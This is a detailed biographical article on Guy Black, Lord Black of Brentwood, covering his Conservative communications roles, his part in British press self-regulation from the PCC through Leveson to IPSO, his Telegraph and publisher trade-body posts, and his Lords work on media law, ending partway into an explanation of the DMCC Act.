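# Guy Black, Lord Black of Brentwood: his career in politics, press regulation and newspapers, and his work on AI in the House of Lords

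## Who is Guy Black, and what did he do for the Conservative Party?

Guy Black, Lord Black of Brentwood (born 6 August 1964), is a British newspaper executive and a Conservative member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament. He is deputy chairman of Telegraph Media Group, which publishes *The Daily Telegraph*. Since January 2026 he has also chaired the News Media Association (NMA), the trade body of British national and local news publishers. In the Lords he has campaigned for AI companies to disclose what journalism they use, license it and pay for it. He began his career working for the Conservative Party and returned in his late thirties to run its dealings with the press.

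He still held all these positions at the end of 2026. UK Parliament's *Lord Black of Brentwood* shows him as a current member and lists the Telegraph post as starting in 2018, with no end date. *About Guy Black*, on his website, still listed both the Telegraph and NMA posts in late November 2026. At the NMA he succeeded Danny Cammiade, chief executive of the local newspaper publisher Tindle, according to Tindle News's *Lord Black of Brentwood becomes NMA Chairman*.

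Black is a life peer, so he holds his seat for life but cannot pass it on to an heir. Peers go through bills line by line, propose amendments, question ministers and sit on committees. The elected House of Commons can usually overrule them, though this may take months. Most peers draw no salary, only an allowance for the days they attend, and the House believes that members who still work elsewhere bring useful knowledge. Its rules therefore allow outside jobs, on conditions. Peers must list their jobs and shareholdings in a public register, and before speaking they must declare any job or stake that bears on the subject. They may not sell parliamentary advice or services. Black can therefore speak on laws that affect the Telegraph's income, provided he declares his post there.

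### From Cambridge to the energy department

Black read history at Peterhouse, Cambridge, from 1982 to 1985. He won the John Cosin Scholarship and the Sir Herbert Butterfield Prize, according to the career list on his website, and took a first. One of his teachers was Maurice Cowling, a Conservative historian with a following on the intellectual right. The Independent's profile *Guy Black*, published at the end of 2003, is the fullest account of these years and draws heavily on unnamed friends and colleagues. Black had started canvassing for the party in the local elections of 1982, and at Cambridge he joined the quarrelsome student Conservative association. A contemporary recalled that he stayed out of its worst fights and was one of the few members nobody hated.

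After Cambridge he spent a year as a trainee at the investment bank BZW and did not enjoy it. Cowling wrote to tell him that the Conservative Research Department wanted recruits, and he joined in 1986. The Department is the party's briefing staff, employed by the party rather than the state. Each desk officer follows an area of policy, writes briefs for ministers, MPs and candidates, and tracks what opponents have said. During the 1987 general election Black sat through the press conferences of the Alliance, the joint ticket of the Liberals and the Social Democrats, and then told Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, about anything that mattered. He has said the experience was worse than dental surgery without anaesthetic.

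Black rose to run the political section of the Conservative Research Department, where his deputy was David Cameron, the future prime minister. The Independent's career summary lists Black only as a desk officer. Cameron arrived from Oxford in 1988 and Black left in 1989, so they cannot have worked together for much more than a year. Press coverage from the time does not make clear how close they became. The Independent's long profile of Black does not mention Cameron, who was then a little-known MP. The connection seems more significant in hindsight because Cameron became prime minister in May 2010 and Black received his peerage two months later.

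His tie to John Wakeham is much better documented. Wakeham was the government's chief whip, the minister responsible for getting the party's MPs to vote with the government, and Conservatives knew him as "the fixers' fixer". Black began writing briefing papers for him, and when Wakeham became energy secretary in 1989, Black went with him as special adviser. Special advisers are temporary civil servants chosen personally by a minister. They are exempt from the civil service's rule of political impartiality, so they can do party-political work such as drafting speeches, talking to MPs and journalists, and judging how people will react to a policy. Their job ends when the minister leaves.

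Wakeham's main task was to privatise the electricity industry. He took the nuclear power stations out of the sale in late 1989 because investors would not bear their costs, and the government sold the regional supply companies in 1990 and a majority of the two big generating companies in 1991. It is hard to establish what Black did on any of this. A former adviser to another minister told The Independent that Wakeham was "a hard taskmaster" and that people assumed anyone working for him must be sharp, which is evidence of Black's reputation more than of his work. In *Lord Black*, a later profile in The Guardian, Wakeham called Black "a great draughtsman" who could canvass opinion, find a consensus and put it into readable language. This praise is more specific, but Wakeham hired Black twice and is hardly a neutral witness.

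From 1988 to 1992, Black was also a Conservative councillor on Brentwood District Council in Essex, where he had grown up. This is his only recorded elected office.

Both jobs ended in 1992, and he spent the next four years in lobbying and public relations. Until 1994 he was an account director at Westminster Strategy, a firm that advised clients on dealing with government. He then became an associate director of Good Relations, an agency in the group of Tim Bell, who had worked on Thatcher's election campaigns. His published career lists don't name his clients or show which industries he represented. In his first Lords speech, Black picked out six former bosses on the Conservative benches, including Bell, Wakeham and Norman Tebbit, the party chairman during the 1987 election, and said it felt "almost like a job interview".

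By 1996 Wakeham was chairman of the Press Complaints Commission (PCC), the newspaper industry's complaints body. He brought Black in as its director that year, and Black stayed until Michael Howard approached him.

### Press secretary to Michael Howard

Howard, a former home secretary, became Conservative leader in November 2003, after the party's MPs had removed Iain Duncan Smith. That made him Leader of the Opposition, the head of the largest party outside government, about eighteen months before an election against Tony Blair's Labour Party. Within days he dismissed the party's director of strategic communications, director of media and head of broadcasting, as The Independent reported in *Senior staff are sacked as new leader makes his mark*.

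Stephen Sherbourne, Howard's chief of staff and Black's former superior at the Research Department, asked Black to talk to Howard, and Black had the job six days after the first approach. He had already told the PCC's chairman that he wanted to leave by the following March, probably for public relations. It was awkward for a press regulator to leave to court newspapers for a party, so the PCC kept him away from any complaint that was political or involved a politician for the rest of his time there, according to HoldtheFrontPage's *PCC chief stepping down to help Tories spin*. His website dates the new job from 2003, although he was to leave the PCC in the New Year, according to its announcement, *Guy Black to step down as Director of the PCC*.

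He was director of communications at Conservative Central Office, the party's headquarters, where he oversaw the whole party's message, and press secretary to Howard, handling the leader's daily dealings with journalists. *Resurrection man*, Singh's report for the trade magazine Marketing Week, says that Howard gave polling, advertising, party broadcasts and membership to a new marketing director, Will Harris from the mobile phone company O2, and gave public relations and communications to Black. Singh likened Black's role to those of Alastair Campbell and Peter Mandelson, who had managed Labour's press under Blair. One party insider told Singh that Black would have "the ultimate say" over how the party presented itself, while Harris would "just run focus groups or appoint advertising agencies". A party spokesman denied that marketing ranked below the press.

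Singh also wrote that the Conservatives stood to win the support of *The Sun*, Britain's biggest-selling daily. The paper had backed Labour in the previous two elections, but its owner, Rupert Murdoch's News International, had hinted that it might return to the Conservatives. Black was a friend of the paper's editor, Rebekah Wade. The friendship had drawn criticism when he was a regulator, but The Independent observed that it had become an advantage overnight. Elliott (2004), in *Howard's gang of three take charge*, named Black, Sherbourne and Rachel Whetstone as the leader's three closest advisers, and thought that few if any of the team could match Black's contacts.

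Most of what journalists wrote about Black in the job dates from his first few months, when they were guessing how he would do. David Ruffley, a Conservative MP who had known him for twenty years, welcomed a team whose members trusted one another after years of infighting at headquarters. Assessments of Black's performance are scarce, partly because he avoided publicity. In a guide to the parties' campaign teams, Elliott and McSmith (2005), in *The strange case of Michael Howard, his father's 'lie'*, wrote that he "deals with the newspapers but tries to keep out his own name". By then he was no longer at the top of the operation. They named Lynton Crosby, an Australian strategist, as the Conservatives' chief spin doctor and listed Black in a supporting role.

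Of the few episodes that show Black at work, the most revealing came in February 2005. Michael Crick, a journalist writing an unauthorised biography of Howard, had found Howard's father's 1947 application for British citizenship. The father had stated that both his parents died in Romania, but Howard's grandfather had been living in London since the 1930s, probably as an illegal immigrant. Howard had just announced plans to limit the number of people allowed to claim asylum. To check his facts, Crick emailed Black and asked for an explanation. About two weeks later the story came out in a sympathetic interview that Howard gave to the *Daily Mail*. Crick, who had meant to publish on the eve of polling day, objected. Elliott and McSmith credit Black with denying Crick the scoop, though they do not establish who set up the interview. Whoever did, the party had used Crick's query to get the story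 out early, in a friendly paper and in Howard's words.

Black dealt more plainly with hostile columnists. In March 2004 Howard flew to Cancún to address executives of Murdoch's News Corp. Glover (2004), in *Mr Howard will not impress the voters by sucking up*, compared the trip with Blair's visit to Australia in 1995 to win Murdoch over, and accused Howard of telling the executives things about the Spanish election that he had not told his own countrymen. Black (2004) replied in *Not just for Rupert*, a letter to *The Spectator*, which had published the column. He said that Howard had made the same comments in Gloucestershire the day before, and had also told the House of Commons that the Iraq war was just. He made these checkable points briefly, but answered the broader charge, that Howard had gone to Mexico for Murdoch's support, only with an assurance that Howard did not speak to please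 "any one person".

In November 2004 Black formally complained to the BBC programme *Newsnight* about a film in which Jeremy Paxman spent a day with Howard in Cornwall. He objected to its tone and to an edit that dropped Howard's answers on Iraq but kept the question Paxman had famously pressed him on years before, about the sacking of a prison governor. The programme's editor called the film fair and accurate (Brown, 2004, *Tories complain over Paxman interview*).

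A bigger row followed during the election campaign in April 2005. The makers of a BBC documentary on heckling had fitted three hecklers with microphones at a Howard meeting near Bolton. Black wrote to the BBC's director of news, Helen Boaden, accusing the corporation of breaching its duty of impartiality during an election, according to Birmingham Post's *Tories angry at Howard heckling*. The BBC rejected the complaint and pointed out that the film also showed people heckling the other parties. In her reply, part of which appears in a BBC report quoted in Azara Blog's *BBC stages heckling of politicians for entertainment* (2005), Boaden assured Black that the event was "considerably less sinister than you fear" and said the newspapers had written it up "on the basis of the information you gave them". If she was right, the Conservatives got a story about BBC bias into the papers even though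 the BBC rejected their complaint.

It is doubtful that all this moved the newspapers much. The *Daily Mail* and *The Daily Telegraph* stayed loyal, and the *Express* had come over from Labour, but their support was conditional. McSmith (2004), in *What use are the big beasts of the Tory press*, reported a warning from the *Mail*'s proprietor that the party had no God-given right to its support. A former party strategist also complained to McSmith that the *Mail* and the *Telegraph* punished any leader who tried to modernise. The same month, Glover (2004), in *Why poor Mr Howard can’t get a good press*, found that Howard was getting bad coverage "even from Tory newspapers".

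A row over spending cuts damaged the party just before the campaign. *The Times*, another Murdoch paper, published remarks on the subject by Howard Flight, a deputy chairman of the party, and Michael Howard barred Flight from standing as a candidate. Most papers thought Howard had overreacted, and only the *Mail* gave him unflagging support, according to *Who needs to canvass when The Times is on your side?* (Glover, 2005). *The Sun* opened the campaign uncommitted. It told readers that the Conservatives "speak our language" on crime and immigration, according to *Does Murdoch still have the power to swing the election?* (Luckhurst, 2005), but in the end it backed Labour again. So Black missed the main target that Singh had described, though it would be unfair to blame him alone. Piers Morgan, a former editor of Murdoch's *News of the World*, told Luckhurst that Murdoch backed whichever party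 he expected to win, and in 2005 few people expected the Conservatives to win.

Labour won its third term on 5 May 2005, with a majority of 66. The Conservatives gained a little over thirty seats to finish with 198, and Howard announced the next day that he would stand down. The Independent (2005) credited Howard with making it respectable to vote Conservative for the first time since the scandals of the 1990s, but judged that the campaign had done nothing to dispel the party's image as the "nasty party". This was a criticism of the party's presentation, which had been Black's job. The Guardian's profile describes the defeat as the low point of Black's career and adds that his time with Howard reportedly ended his wish to be an MP.

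No press report gives the day he left. By September he had joined the Telegraph as corporate affairs director. Its chief executive, Murdoch MacLennan, told Press Gazette that he valued Black's "experience at the highest levels of politics and of the newspaper industry".

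## What did he do as a press regulator, and how was that system judged?

From 1991 to 2014 most British newspapers regulated themselves by voluntarily funding a shared complaints body and agreeing to follow its rules. Black held two of the most important posts in this system. He was director of the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) from 1996 to 2003, and in 2009 he became chairman of the Press Standards Board of Finance (PressBoF), which raised the PCC's money from publishers. After the PCC lost its authority in 2011 over phone hacking, Black led the industry's effort to design a successor in which Parliament would have no role.

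### How the PCC worked

In 1990 a committee under the lawyer Sir David Calcutt recommended replacing the discredited Press Council with the PCC, and gave newspapers eighteen months to prove that a voluntary body could work. Calcutt concluded in 1993 that it had failed and proposed a tribunal set up by law. The government did not create one, but publishers still feared that it might. Wakeham, Black's former minister, became chairman of the PCC in 1995 and later said that the industry had wanted "someone on side with the government". His remark appears in *The Press Complaints Commission and its Effectiveness*, a chapter of the 2012 report from the public inquiry into press conduct led by the judge Sir Brian Leveson.

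Publishers paid for the PCC through a levy. National newspapers contributed 54%, regional papers 39% and magazines 7%, according to Black's evidence in the Leveson Inquiry's *Self-Regulation of the Press*. The nationals divided their share by a formula based on each company's newsprint use and number of titles, and kept the individual bills secret even from PressBoF. PressBoF also appointed the PCC's chairman and had to approve any change in its role. In Black's last year the Commission had ten public members and seven editors. A separate committee, entirely of editors and executives, wrote the rulebook, the Editors' Code of Practice.

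Complaining was free. A member of the PCC's staff sifted out complaints the Code did not cover, such as those about taste, and sent the rest to the editor, who had seven days to answer. The PCC then passed letters between the two sides to seek a settlement, often a correction or an apology. If they could not agree, the Commission ruled on whether the paper had breached the Code. It relied on what the parties chose to tell it, because it could not demand documents or sworn evidence. It could hold hearings but never did.

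The main penalty was a critical ruling for the paper to print. The chairman could also admonish an editor in writing or refer the matter to the editor's employer. The PCC could not fine a newspaper or award compensation, and a publisher that disliked its decisions could leave the system.

### Director under Wakeham

With so few powers, the PCC depended on persuasion, which was much of Black's job. He described this work in April 2014, when he appeared at the Old Bailey as a character witness for Stuart Kuttner, a former managing editor of the *News of the World* who was on trial for conspiring to hack phones. In Hickman's *Phone Hacking Trial*, Black recalls that Wakeham had advised him to get to know Kuttner. When a difficult complaint arrived, or reporters were crowding a grieving town, Kuttner was "virtually always the first person I spoke to". Together they got newspapers to withdraw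 their reporters from Dunblane after the school shooting of 1996 and from Omagh after the bombing of 1998. The jury acquitted Kuttner in June 2014.

The biggest change to the Code in these years followed the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, in August 1997, when photographers were pursuing her car. The new version banned pictures obtained through "persistent pursuit" and made editors responsible for what they bought from freelances as well as for their own staff's work. It extended privacy protection to any place, public or private, where a person could reasonably expect privacy. It protected children throughout their time at school and barred editors from using a parent's fame as the sole justification for writing about a child's private life. Editors changed "should not" to "must not" throughout.

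It is hard to say how much of this was Black's doing. Wakeham told Leveson that he himself had persuaded the industry to accept the revision. Black told the Old Bailey that the changes on paparazzi, harassment and grief were "very largely down to the meticulous work of Stuart". The editors' committee had the final say on the wording, so Black probably acted as a go-between.

The new rules on children mattered most immediately to Princes William and Harry, who were fifteen and twelve when their mother died. The PCC brokered an understanding under which newspapers left them alone at school, while the Palace provided occasional photographs and news. Wakeham later told the Lords that the princes' treatment was one of the PCC's successes. The understanding kept photographers away, but the PCC could not stop covert methods that nobody had reported. In January 2025 the publisher of *The Sun* apologised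 to Harry for serious intrusion between 1996 and 2011, including unlawful acts by private investigators working for the paper. That period includes all of Black's time as director.

### The Human Rights Act

Black and Wakeham also lobbied over what became the Human Rights Act 1998. The Act allowed people to rely on the European Convention on Human Rights in British courts. The Convention protects private life as well as free expression, so newspapers feared that judges would use it to develop a privacy law, which Parliament had never passed. They first asked for an exemption, but the government refused. Wakeham raised the matter in the Lords in February 1998. The home secretary, Jack Straw, then telephoned him, and over several meetings they negotiated what became section 12 of the Act.

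Section 12 applies whenever a court is considering an order that might restrict free expression. The judge should normally give the publisher a chance to be heard before making the order, and should not stop publication before trial unless the claimant is likely to win. The judge must have particular regard to freedom of expression. In cases about journalism, the judge must also consider the public interest, how far the material is already public, and whether the publisher has followed "any relevant privacy code" (quoted in Cooper, 2012, *Jack Straw calls for privacy law*). The last requirement gave the editors' own Code some weight in court.

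Wakeham did the negotiating, and there is little direct evidence of what Black did. When Black resigned, Sir Christopher Meyer, who had become chairman in 2003, credited him with helping to protect self-regulation from "numerous pieces of legislation", naming the Human Rights, Data Protection and Youth Justice Acts. The tribute suggests what the PCC valued in him, though farewell tributes tend to be generous. Leveson quoted it as evidence against the PCC. He could not see why a body that handled complaints about newspapers should lobby for them when they had powerful advocates of their own.

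The campaign had limited success. Judges still developed a privacy law from the Act, and Wakeham later admitted to the Lords that he was not sure it had entirely worked.

### Too close to editors?

Critics had said for years that Black was too friendly with the people whose papers he regulated. He had been on holiday with Rebekah Wade (later Brooks), who edited the *News of the World* and then *The Sun*. In 2003 *The Independent* reported unease among broadsheet editors, including Charles Moore of *The Daily Telegraph*, after the PCC had let off two tabloids over payments for stories. The paper said it might be "simplistic" to draw a conclusion from this, and two rulings are thin evidence of favouritism. But Black's successor, Tim Toulmin, told *The Independent* that the long-standing criticism of the PCC as too close to editors was "fair enough", and promised not to make friends with them.

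The PCC marked its tenth birthday in February 2001 with a party for 600 people, including Prince Charles, cabinet ministers and Kylie Minogue. According to The Guardian, the *Telegraph* dismissed it as "a frothy Hello!-type party".

Black could fairly have answered that a regulator without legal powers has to know editors well enough to ring them at night. The press withdrawals from Dunblane and Omagh depended on such contacts. But the same contacts made it harder for complainants to believe that the PCC was neutral.

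### Phone hacking and PressBoF

In 2006 police arrested the royal editor of the *News of the World* for intercepting voicemail messages. The PCC looked into phone hacking at the paper in 2007 and again in 2009, and both times found no evidence that it was more widespread. The commission relied largely on what the paper told it. Leveson called the two reports "ineffectual and inadequate" and said they had given false comfort to politicians and the public. In July 2011 *The Guardian* reported that the *News of the World* had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. David Cameron, by then prime minister, said the PCC had failed, and he set up the Inquiry.

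Black wrote neither report. He had left the PCC more than three years before the first, and had chaired PressBoF for only about two months when the second came out. PressBoF had no say in individual cases, and he told Leveson that he normally met the Commission once a year. But he bears some responsibility for the terms on which the PCC worked after 2009. Baroness Buscombe, its chairman from that year, called the PCC's shortage of money "a fundamental problem". An internal review in 2010 found that the PCC's funding had not risen in real terms for five years, although its work had grown. Black replied that PressBoF had never refused a request for more money. Leveson accepted this but thought it missed the point, since the PCC knew who its paymaster was and was cheap to run because it did so little.

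The industry also limited what the PCC could reform. When Buscombe began a review of its governance in 2009, publishers made clear that funding, independence and sanctions were "decidedly off limits", according to evidence that Leveson quotes. In January 2011 Northern & Shell, which owned the *Express* and *Star* papers, stopped paying and left. Black and his fellow directors tried hard to bring it back. Black called such departures "part of the price we pay for maintaining voluntary membership". Leveson replied that he "entirely" disagreed if Black meant the price was acceptable.

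Buscombe resigned in July 2011. Black announced in October that Lord Hunt, a solicitor and former Conservative cabinet minister, would take over, and praised his "unshakeable commitment" to press freedom and self-regulation, according to Inforrm's *Lord Hunt appointed as new chairman of PCC* (2011). An independent assessor oversaw the choice for the first time. Leveson still judged the process neither transparent nor impartial, partly because the advertisement required candidates to believe in self-regulation.

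Black told the Inquiry, "I never believed the PCC to be a regulator". The PCC called itself one on its website, and as recently as August 2011 it had published a rebuttal of an academic who called it a mediator. Black's description was accurate, and Leveson reached the same view, but it was awkward because publishers had spent twenty years telling Parliament that the PCC made a statutory regulator unnecessary.

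### The plan he put to Leveson

In the Leveson Inquiry's *The Self Regulatory Model Proposed by the PCC and PressBoF*, Black conceded that the PCC "ultimately failed" and that its response to phone hacking was inadequate. He argued for "wholesale change, but within the framework of self regulation". In 2012, he submitted a detailed plan that built on Hunt's ideas. Its central condition, quoted in The Independent's *Newspaper industry sets out radical reform of ethics rules*, was "no role for Government or Parliament".

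The plan replaced loose membership with contracts of at least five years, which a publisher could not end early on its own. Each publisher would promise to follow the Code, pay its share and cooperate with investigations. The new regulator would have a board of four independent members and three from the press. One arm would handle complaints much as the PCC had. Another would investigate serious or repeated failures, and the board could then impose fines. Publishers would also file yearly reports on their own standards. A funding body run by the industry would set the budget, name the press members of the board and approve changes to the regulations.

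Leveson called this a significant improvement on the PCC. In the Leveson Inquiry's *Conclusions and Recommendations for Future Regulation of the Press*, he welcomed the yearly reports and the standards arm but found the extent of industry control "a fundamental flaw". Serving editors would still help decide complaints, and the industry would keep control of the Code and the money. Nothing guaranteed that the system would outlast its first five years, and it was uncertain whether Northern & Shell would join. According to Press Gazette, Leveson said at the report's launch, "I cannot recommend the adoption of the approach proposed by Lord Black".

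Leveson was harsher about how the industry had prepared the plan. The Leveson Inquiry's *Analysis of the Model Proposed by the PCC and PressBoF* records three rounds of consultation with publishers and none with the public, which he found "extraordinary". Black said there had been no opportunity to consult the public. Victims of press abuse who took part in the Inquiry thought the plan too similar to the PCC. The plan also gave publishers little reason to join. One proposed incentive was to restrict press cards to journalists whose employers accepted an ethical code, but the body that issues the cards had voted against this in July 2012, and Leveson feared that it would amount to licensing journalists.

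Black and Hunt made progress with publishers, but very late. According to Leveson (2012), in *Lord Justice Leveson's statement on the publication of his report*, two submissions stating that most of the industry was now ready to sign contracts arrived on the Monday of publication week, when the report was already at the printer.

### Two royal charters and IPSO

Leveson wanted the press to set up its own regulator, independent of editors and politicians. A separate body, with a basis in law, would check that the regulator met certain standards. 5RB's *Recommends an independent regulator underpinned by statute*, a summary by a barristers' chambers, adds that he wanted cheap arbitration for people with legal claims against newspapers, with "cost consequences" for anyone who refused to use it.

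Cameron disliked the idea of a press law. In March 2013 the three main parties agreed instead on a royal charter, a document that the monarch issues on ministers' advice. It would create a Press Recognition Panel to approve regulators that met Leveson's criteria. Publishers objected that politicians had written the charter and that Parliament could amend it by a two-thirds vote in each House. In April PressBoF put forward its own charter, with the support of the five largest newspaper groups.

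The Guardian's 2013 profile describes Black as the "invisible hand" behind Cameron's decision to delay the parties' charter and consider the industry's. The profile relies heavily on unnamed executives, so this may overstate his influence. It also reports that publishers had nearly dropped him as their negotiator after Leveson's report because he was so closely associated with the PCC. The parties' charter barred working peers such as Black from taking part in the new system, while the industry's expressly allowed them.

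Ministers rejected the industry's charter in October 2013. PressBoF went to court to block the rival charter but lost, and the Queen approved it at the end of the month. Publishers did not have to use it, and most chose not to. In September 2014 they replaced the PCC with the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which has not applied for recognition under the charter. According to Guy Black's website, he chaired PressBoF until that year. Some accounts give 2016 instead, probably because the company was not wound up until then.

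Hacked Off, which campaigns for victims of press abuse, argues in its *Written evidence (PRG0011)* that IPSO "is essentially the Hunt-Black plan". IPSO does resemble the plan, with its contracts with publishers, a standards arm, the power to fine and a funding body run by the industry. Black failed to persuade Leveson but largely got the system he had argued for. In *Media Bill*, a letter to constituents, the Conservative MP Seely puts IPSO's coverage at 95% of national newspapers by circulation, though *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times* stayed out.

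In 2018 Black became a director of the Regulatory Funding Company, which collects the money for IPSO, and in 2021 he became its vice-chairman. *The Politico-Media Nexus Behind Britain's 'Sham' Press Regulator*, a hostile commentary by Sparkes on the campaigning website Byline Investigates, objects to a serving party politician holding such a post. Its point about consistency deserves an answer, because publishers had rejected the parties' charter in order to keep politicians out of press regulation. Black's supporters could say that he sits there as a newspaper executive and that the company does not decide complaints.

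### The fight over section 40

Parliament had passed section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 to encourage publishers to join a recognised regulator. In English courts the loser normally pays most of the winner's legal costs. Section 40 would have changed this for libel, privacy and similar claims against news publishers. A publisher outside a recognised regulator would normally have had to pay both sides' costs even if it won, while a member would normally not have had to pay the claimant's costs even if it lost. Courts could have made exceptions where arbitration would not have settled the dispute, or where applying these rules would have been unjust.

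Ministers never brought the rule into force, but they kept the power to do so. In a Lords debate in November 2023, recorded on Parallel Parliament, Black called it "pernicious and draconian" and declared his directorship of the Regulatory Funding Company. He argued that a paper could print a true story, win in court and still face a ruinous bill, simply because it had refused on principle to join a regulator approved by a state-backed panel. On his website, he compares this to holding a gun to the head of the press for the first time since 1695, when England stopped licensing printers. The News Media Association's *Media Bill Report Stage Third Reading Briefing Repeal of Section 40* (2024) adds that rich claimants could have used the rule to frighten reputable publishers.

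The danger was greatest for small publishers, who could not have counted on a judge making an exception. But Black's speeches did not mention these exceptions, and his language could be extravagant. He told peers that if ministers had ever used section 40, it would have been "the day that liberty died in this country" (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 Lord Black of Brentwood contributions to the Media Act 2024*). No minister would have told a newspaper what to print. The parties had added a layer of official approval to a voluntary system, and people disagreed over how easily a future government could abuse it.

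Supporters of section 40 also claimed to be defending press freedom. Earl Attlee, a Conservative peer, argued in *‘Section 40’ would protect media freedom* that it would shield independently regulated publishers from lawsuits by rich people. He and Baroness Hollins had tried to write similar rules into a data protection bill. Black called their amendments "grossly irresponsible" in the Lords in November 2017, the News Media Association reported. Peers later backed a version of the amendments, but the Commons rejected it in 2018.

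The Conservatives promised repeal in their 2017 and 2019 manifestos and carried it out in the Media Act 2024, one of the last laws passed before that year's election. During the Lords debates Lord Lipsey, a Labour peer, called the repeal a "bribe to the newspapers" and IPSO a "phoney regulator" that upheld only 0.56% of complaints, according to The Sunday Post. That figure is limited evidence against IPSO, because many complaints fall outside its rules or concern the same article. Black replied that Lipsey was stuck in a vanished past. Publishers still have one financial reason to join a recognised regulator after the repeal. Under other sections of the 2013 Act, courts can award exemplary damages, which are meant to punish, against publishers that have not joined one, but generally not against members.

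## What has he done at the Telegraph, in publishers' trade bodies and in the House of Lords?

Black held his later posts in press regulation alongside his job at the Telegraph. As corporate affairs director from 2005, he reported directly to the chief executive, Murdoch MacLennan. A corporate affairs director handles a company's dealings with government, regulators, other media and its own industry, and has no part in editing the paper. According to Press Gazette, he was to work across all departments to "build the Telegraph's voice in the public arena", although the company also kept its outside public relations firm, Brown Lloyd James.

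The UK Parliament lists Black as an executive director at the Telegraph until 2018 and deputy chairman since then. His visible work as deputy chairman has been speaking for the company, and for newspapers generally, in Parliament and in trade bodies.

### Who owns the Telegraph now?

The German publisher Axel Springer, which also owns *Bild*, *Welt*, Politico and Business Insider, completed its £575 million purchase of Telegraph Media Group on 30 June 2026. Tobitt (2026), in *Axel Springer promises ‘AI-powered transformation’ as it completes Telegraph deal*, describes the three years of uncertainty before the sale. In June 2023 Lloyds bank took control of the group to recover debts from its owners, the Barclay family. RedBird IMI, a venture funded mostly from the United Arab Emirates, then agreed to pay off £1.2 billion of the family's debts and take over the papers. The *Telegraph*'s journalists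 revolted, and the Conservative government changed the law to keep foreign states from owning newspapers. In 2025 the American firm RedBird offered £500 million, with its Emirati partner holding no more than 15%, but later withdrew. The *Daily Mail*'s owner, DMGT, agreed a purchase that November. Official investigations delayed that purchase, and Axel Springer outbid DMGT.

Black took part in one stage of this as a legislator. In July 2025 the Lords debated regulations that would let foreign state investors hold passive stakes of up to 15% in British newspapers. The RedBird bid needed the regulations, and the Liberal Democrats proposed an amendment to block them. In Parallel Parliament's *Enterprise Act 2002 (Mergers Involving Newspaper Enterprises and Foreign Powers) Regulations 2025* (2025), Black urges peers not to "fall for it". He declared his post, said he had thought "long and hard"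 about speaking at all, and promised never to compromise the paper's independence. The rules allowed him to speak, but few of his speeches have had such a direct bearing on his employer's future.

Black kept his post under the new owner. Axel Springer replaced the chief executive, Anna Jones, with Carolin Hulshoff Pol, who had run *Welt* and *Bild*, but a Terrence Higgins Trust announcement in July 2026 still described Black as deputy chairman. It is less clear how much say the position gives him. Rusbridger (2026) argues in *Mathias Döpfner* that the *Telegraph*'s fortunes now depend on one man, Axel Springer's chief executive.

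In October 2026 the company told staff that it would cut up to 100 jobs as it became a "global, AI-powered" business (Brooker, 2026, *Telegraph cuts up to 100 jobs as it targets being 'global, AI-powered'*). The scale shocked staff because Axel Springer had promised investment. Hulshoff Pol wrote that the long sale had limited the paper's ability to invest and adapt. The company plans to use AI to "reinvent the reader experience", find more readers abroad and earn more from sources such as events, puzzles and licensing. So the publisher Black speaks for wants to use AI heavily itself, and has a growing interest in selling licences.

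### The trade bodies

Publishers often want the same things from governments, so they pay trade associations to lobby for them. Black has held posts in such bodies at every level from national to worldwide. Since 2009 he has chaired the Commonwealth Press Union Media Trust, which promotes press freedom and the training of journalists in Commonwealth countries. In 2020 he joined the supervisory board of WAN-IFRA, the World Association of News Publishers, which defends the right of journalists and publishers to work independently.

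His European work was more about commerce. In November 2014 the European Newspaper Publishers Association (ENPA), which lobbied EU institutions, elected him president at a meeting in Oslo. In the News Media Association's *Lord Black Elected ENPA President*, he lists data protection, copyright, taxation and the "right to be forgotten" as the main issues. The same meeting called for a binding exemption for journalism from the EU's planned data protection law. Copyright was one of the issues he raised eight years before ChatGPT appeared.

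ENPA presidents could serve for four years, but Black was president for little more than one. His UK parliamentary register of interests shows that he left ENPA's board and became vice-president of another publishers' association, News Media Europe, on the same day in December 2015. He later became News Media Europe's press freedom commissioner.

Black became chairman of the NMA on 1 January 2026. Tindle News quotes the NMA's chief executive, Owen Meredith, praising Black's knowledge of press freedom and digital competition and his "political acumen". The NMA does not always want governments to intervene online. In *Questions of Trust*, a guest article for Hacked Off in November 2026, Petley criticises it for lobbying against plans to give trustworthy news more prominence online.

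### His media work in the Lords before AI

Black became a life peer in July 2010, and that November he spoke against the cost of "no win, no fee" cases in libel and privacy. Under these agreements, a claimant's lawyer charged nothing if the case was lost but could charge up to double the usual fee if it was won. A newspaper that lost had to pay this "success fee" on top of the ordinary bill, and often the claimant's insurance premium too, so even a paper with a good defence had reason to settle. But the agreements also allowed people who could never have afforded a lawyer to sue.

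In January 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that making the *Daily Mirror* pay success fees after it lost to the model Naomi Campbell had breached the paper's right to free expression. In 2013 Parliament stopped winners in most civil cases from recovering such fees from the losing side, but publishers had to wait until 2019 for the change to apply to libel and privacy cases.

He also sat on three committees related to his newspaper work. The first, in 2011 and 2012, examined privacy injunctions, including "super-injunctions", which stop newspapers from reporting even that the injunction exists. It advised against a new privacy law. The second, in 2019 and 2020, studied how digital technology was affecting democracy. The third, which he joined in 2021, examined the draft Online Safety Bill, which would make platforms protect users from illegal and harmful material.

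That bill exempted news publishers, and in 2023 some peers tried to narrow the exemption. They argued that almost anyone could qualify, since a publisher needed a code of standards but the code "could say anything". They wanted to limit the exemption to broadcasters and members of an officially recognised press regulator. In the debates, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Black answered that no serious publisher would ever join such a regulator, so nearly the whole press would come under Ofcom, the state communications regulator. Most publishers had by then refused to join for a decade, so his prediction was sound. The exemption survived with its loose definition unchanged.

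Outside the media, he has spoken often on HIV, bone health, animal welfare, music education and independent schools.

### How the DMCC Act can force a price

Black's later arguments about AI draw most on the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (the DMCC Act), which created a way to make a dominant technology company pay for what it uses. The competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), administers this system through its Digital Markets Unit.

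The CMA must first give a company "strategic market status" for a particular activity, such as search, rather than for its whole business. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (2024) sets two main tests. The company must have "substantial and entrenched market power" in the activity, meaning rivals are unlikely to weaken it soon. It must also hold "a position of strategic significance", for example because many other businesses depend on it. The activity must be linked to the United Kingdom, and the company's yearly turnover must be above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The CMA must carry out a formal investigation before deciding.

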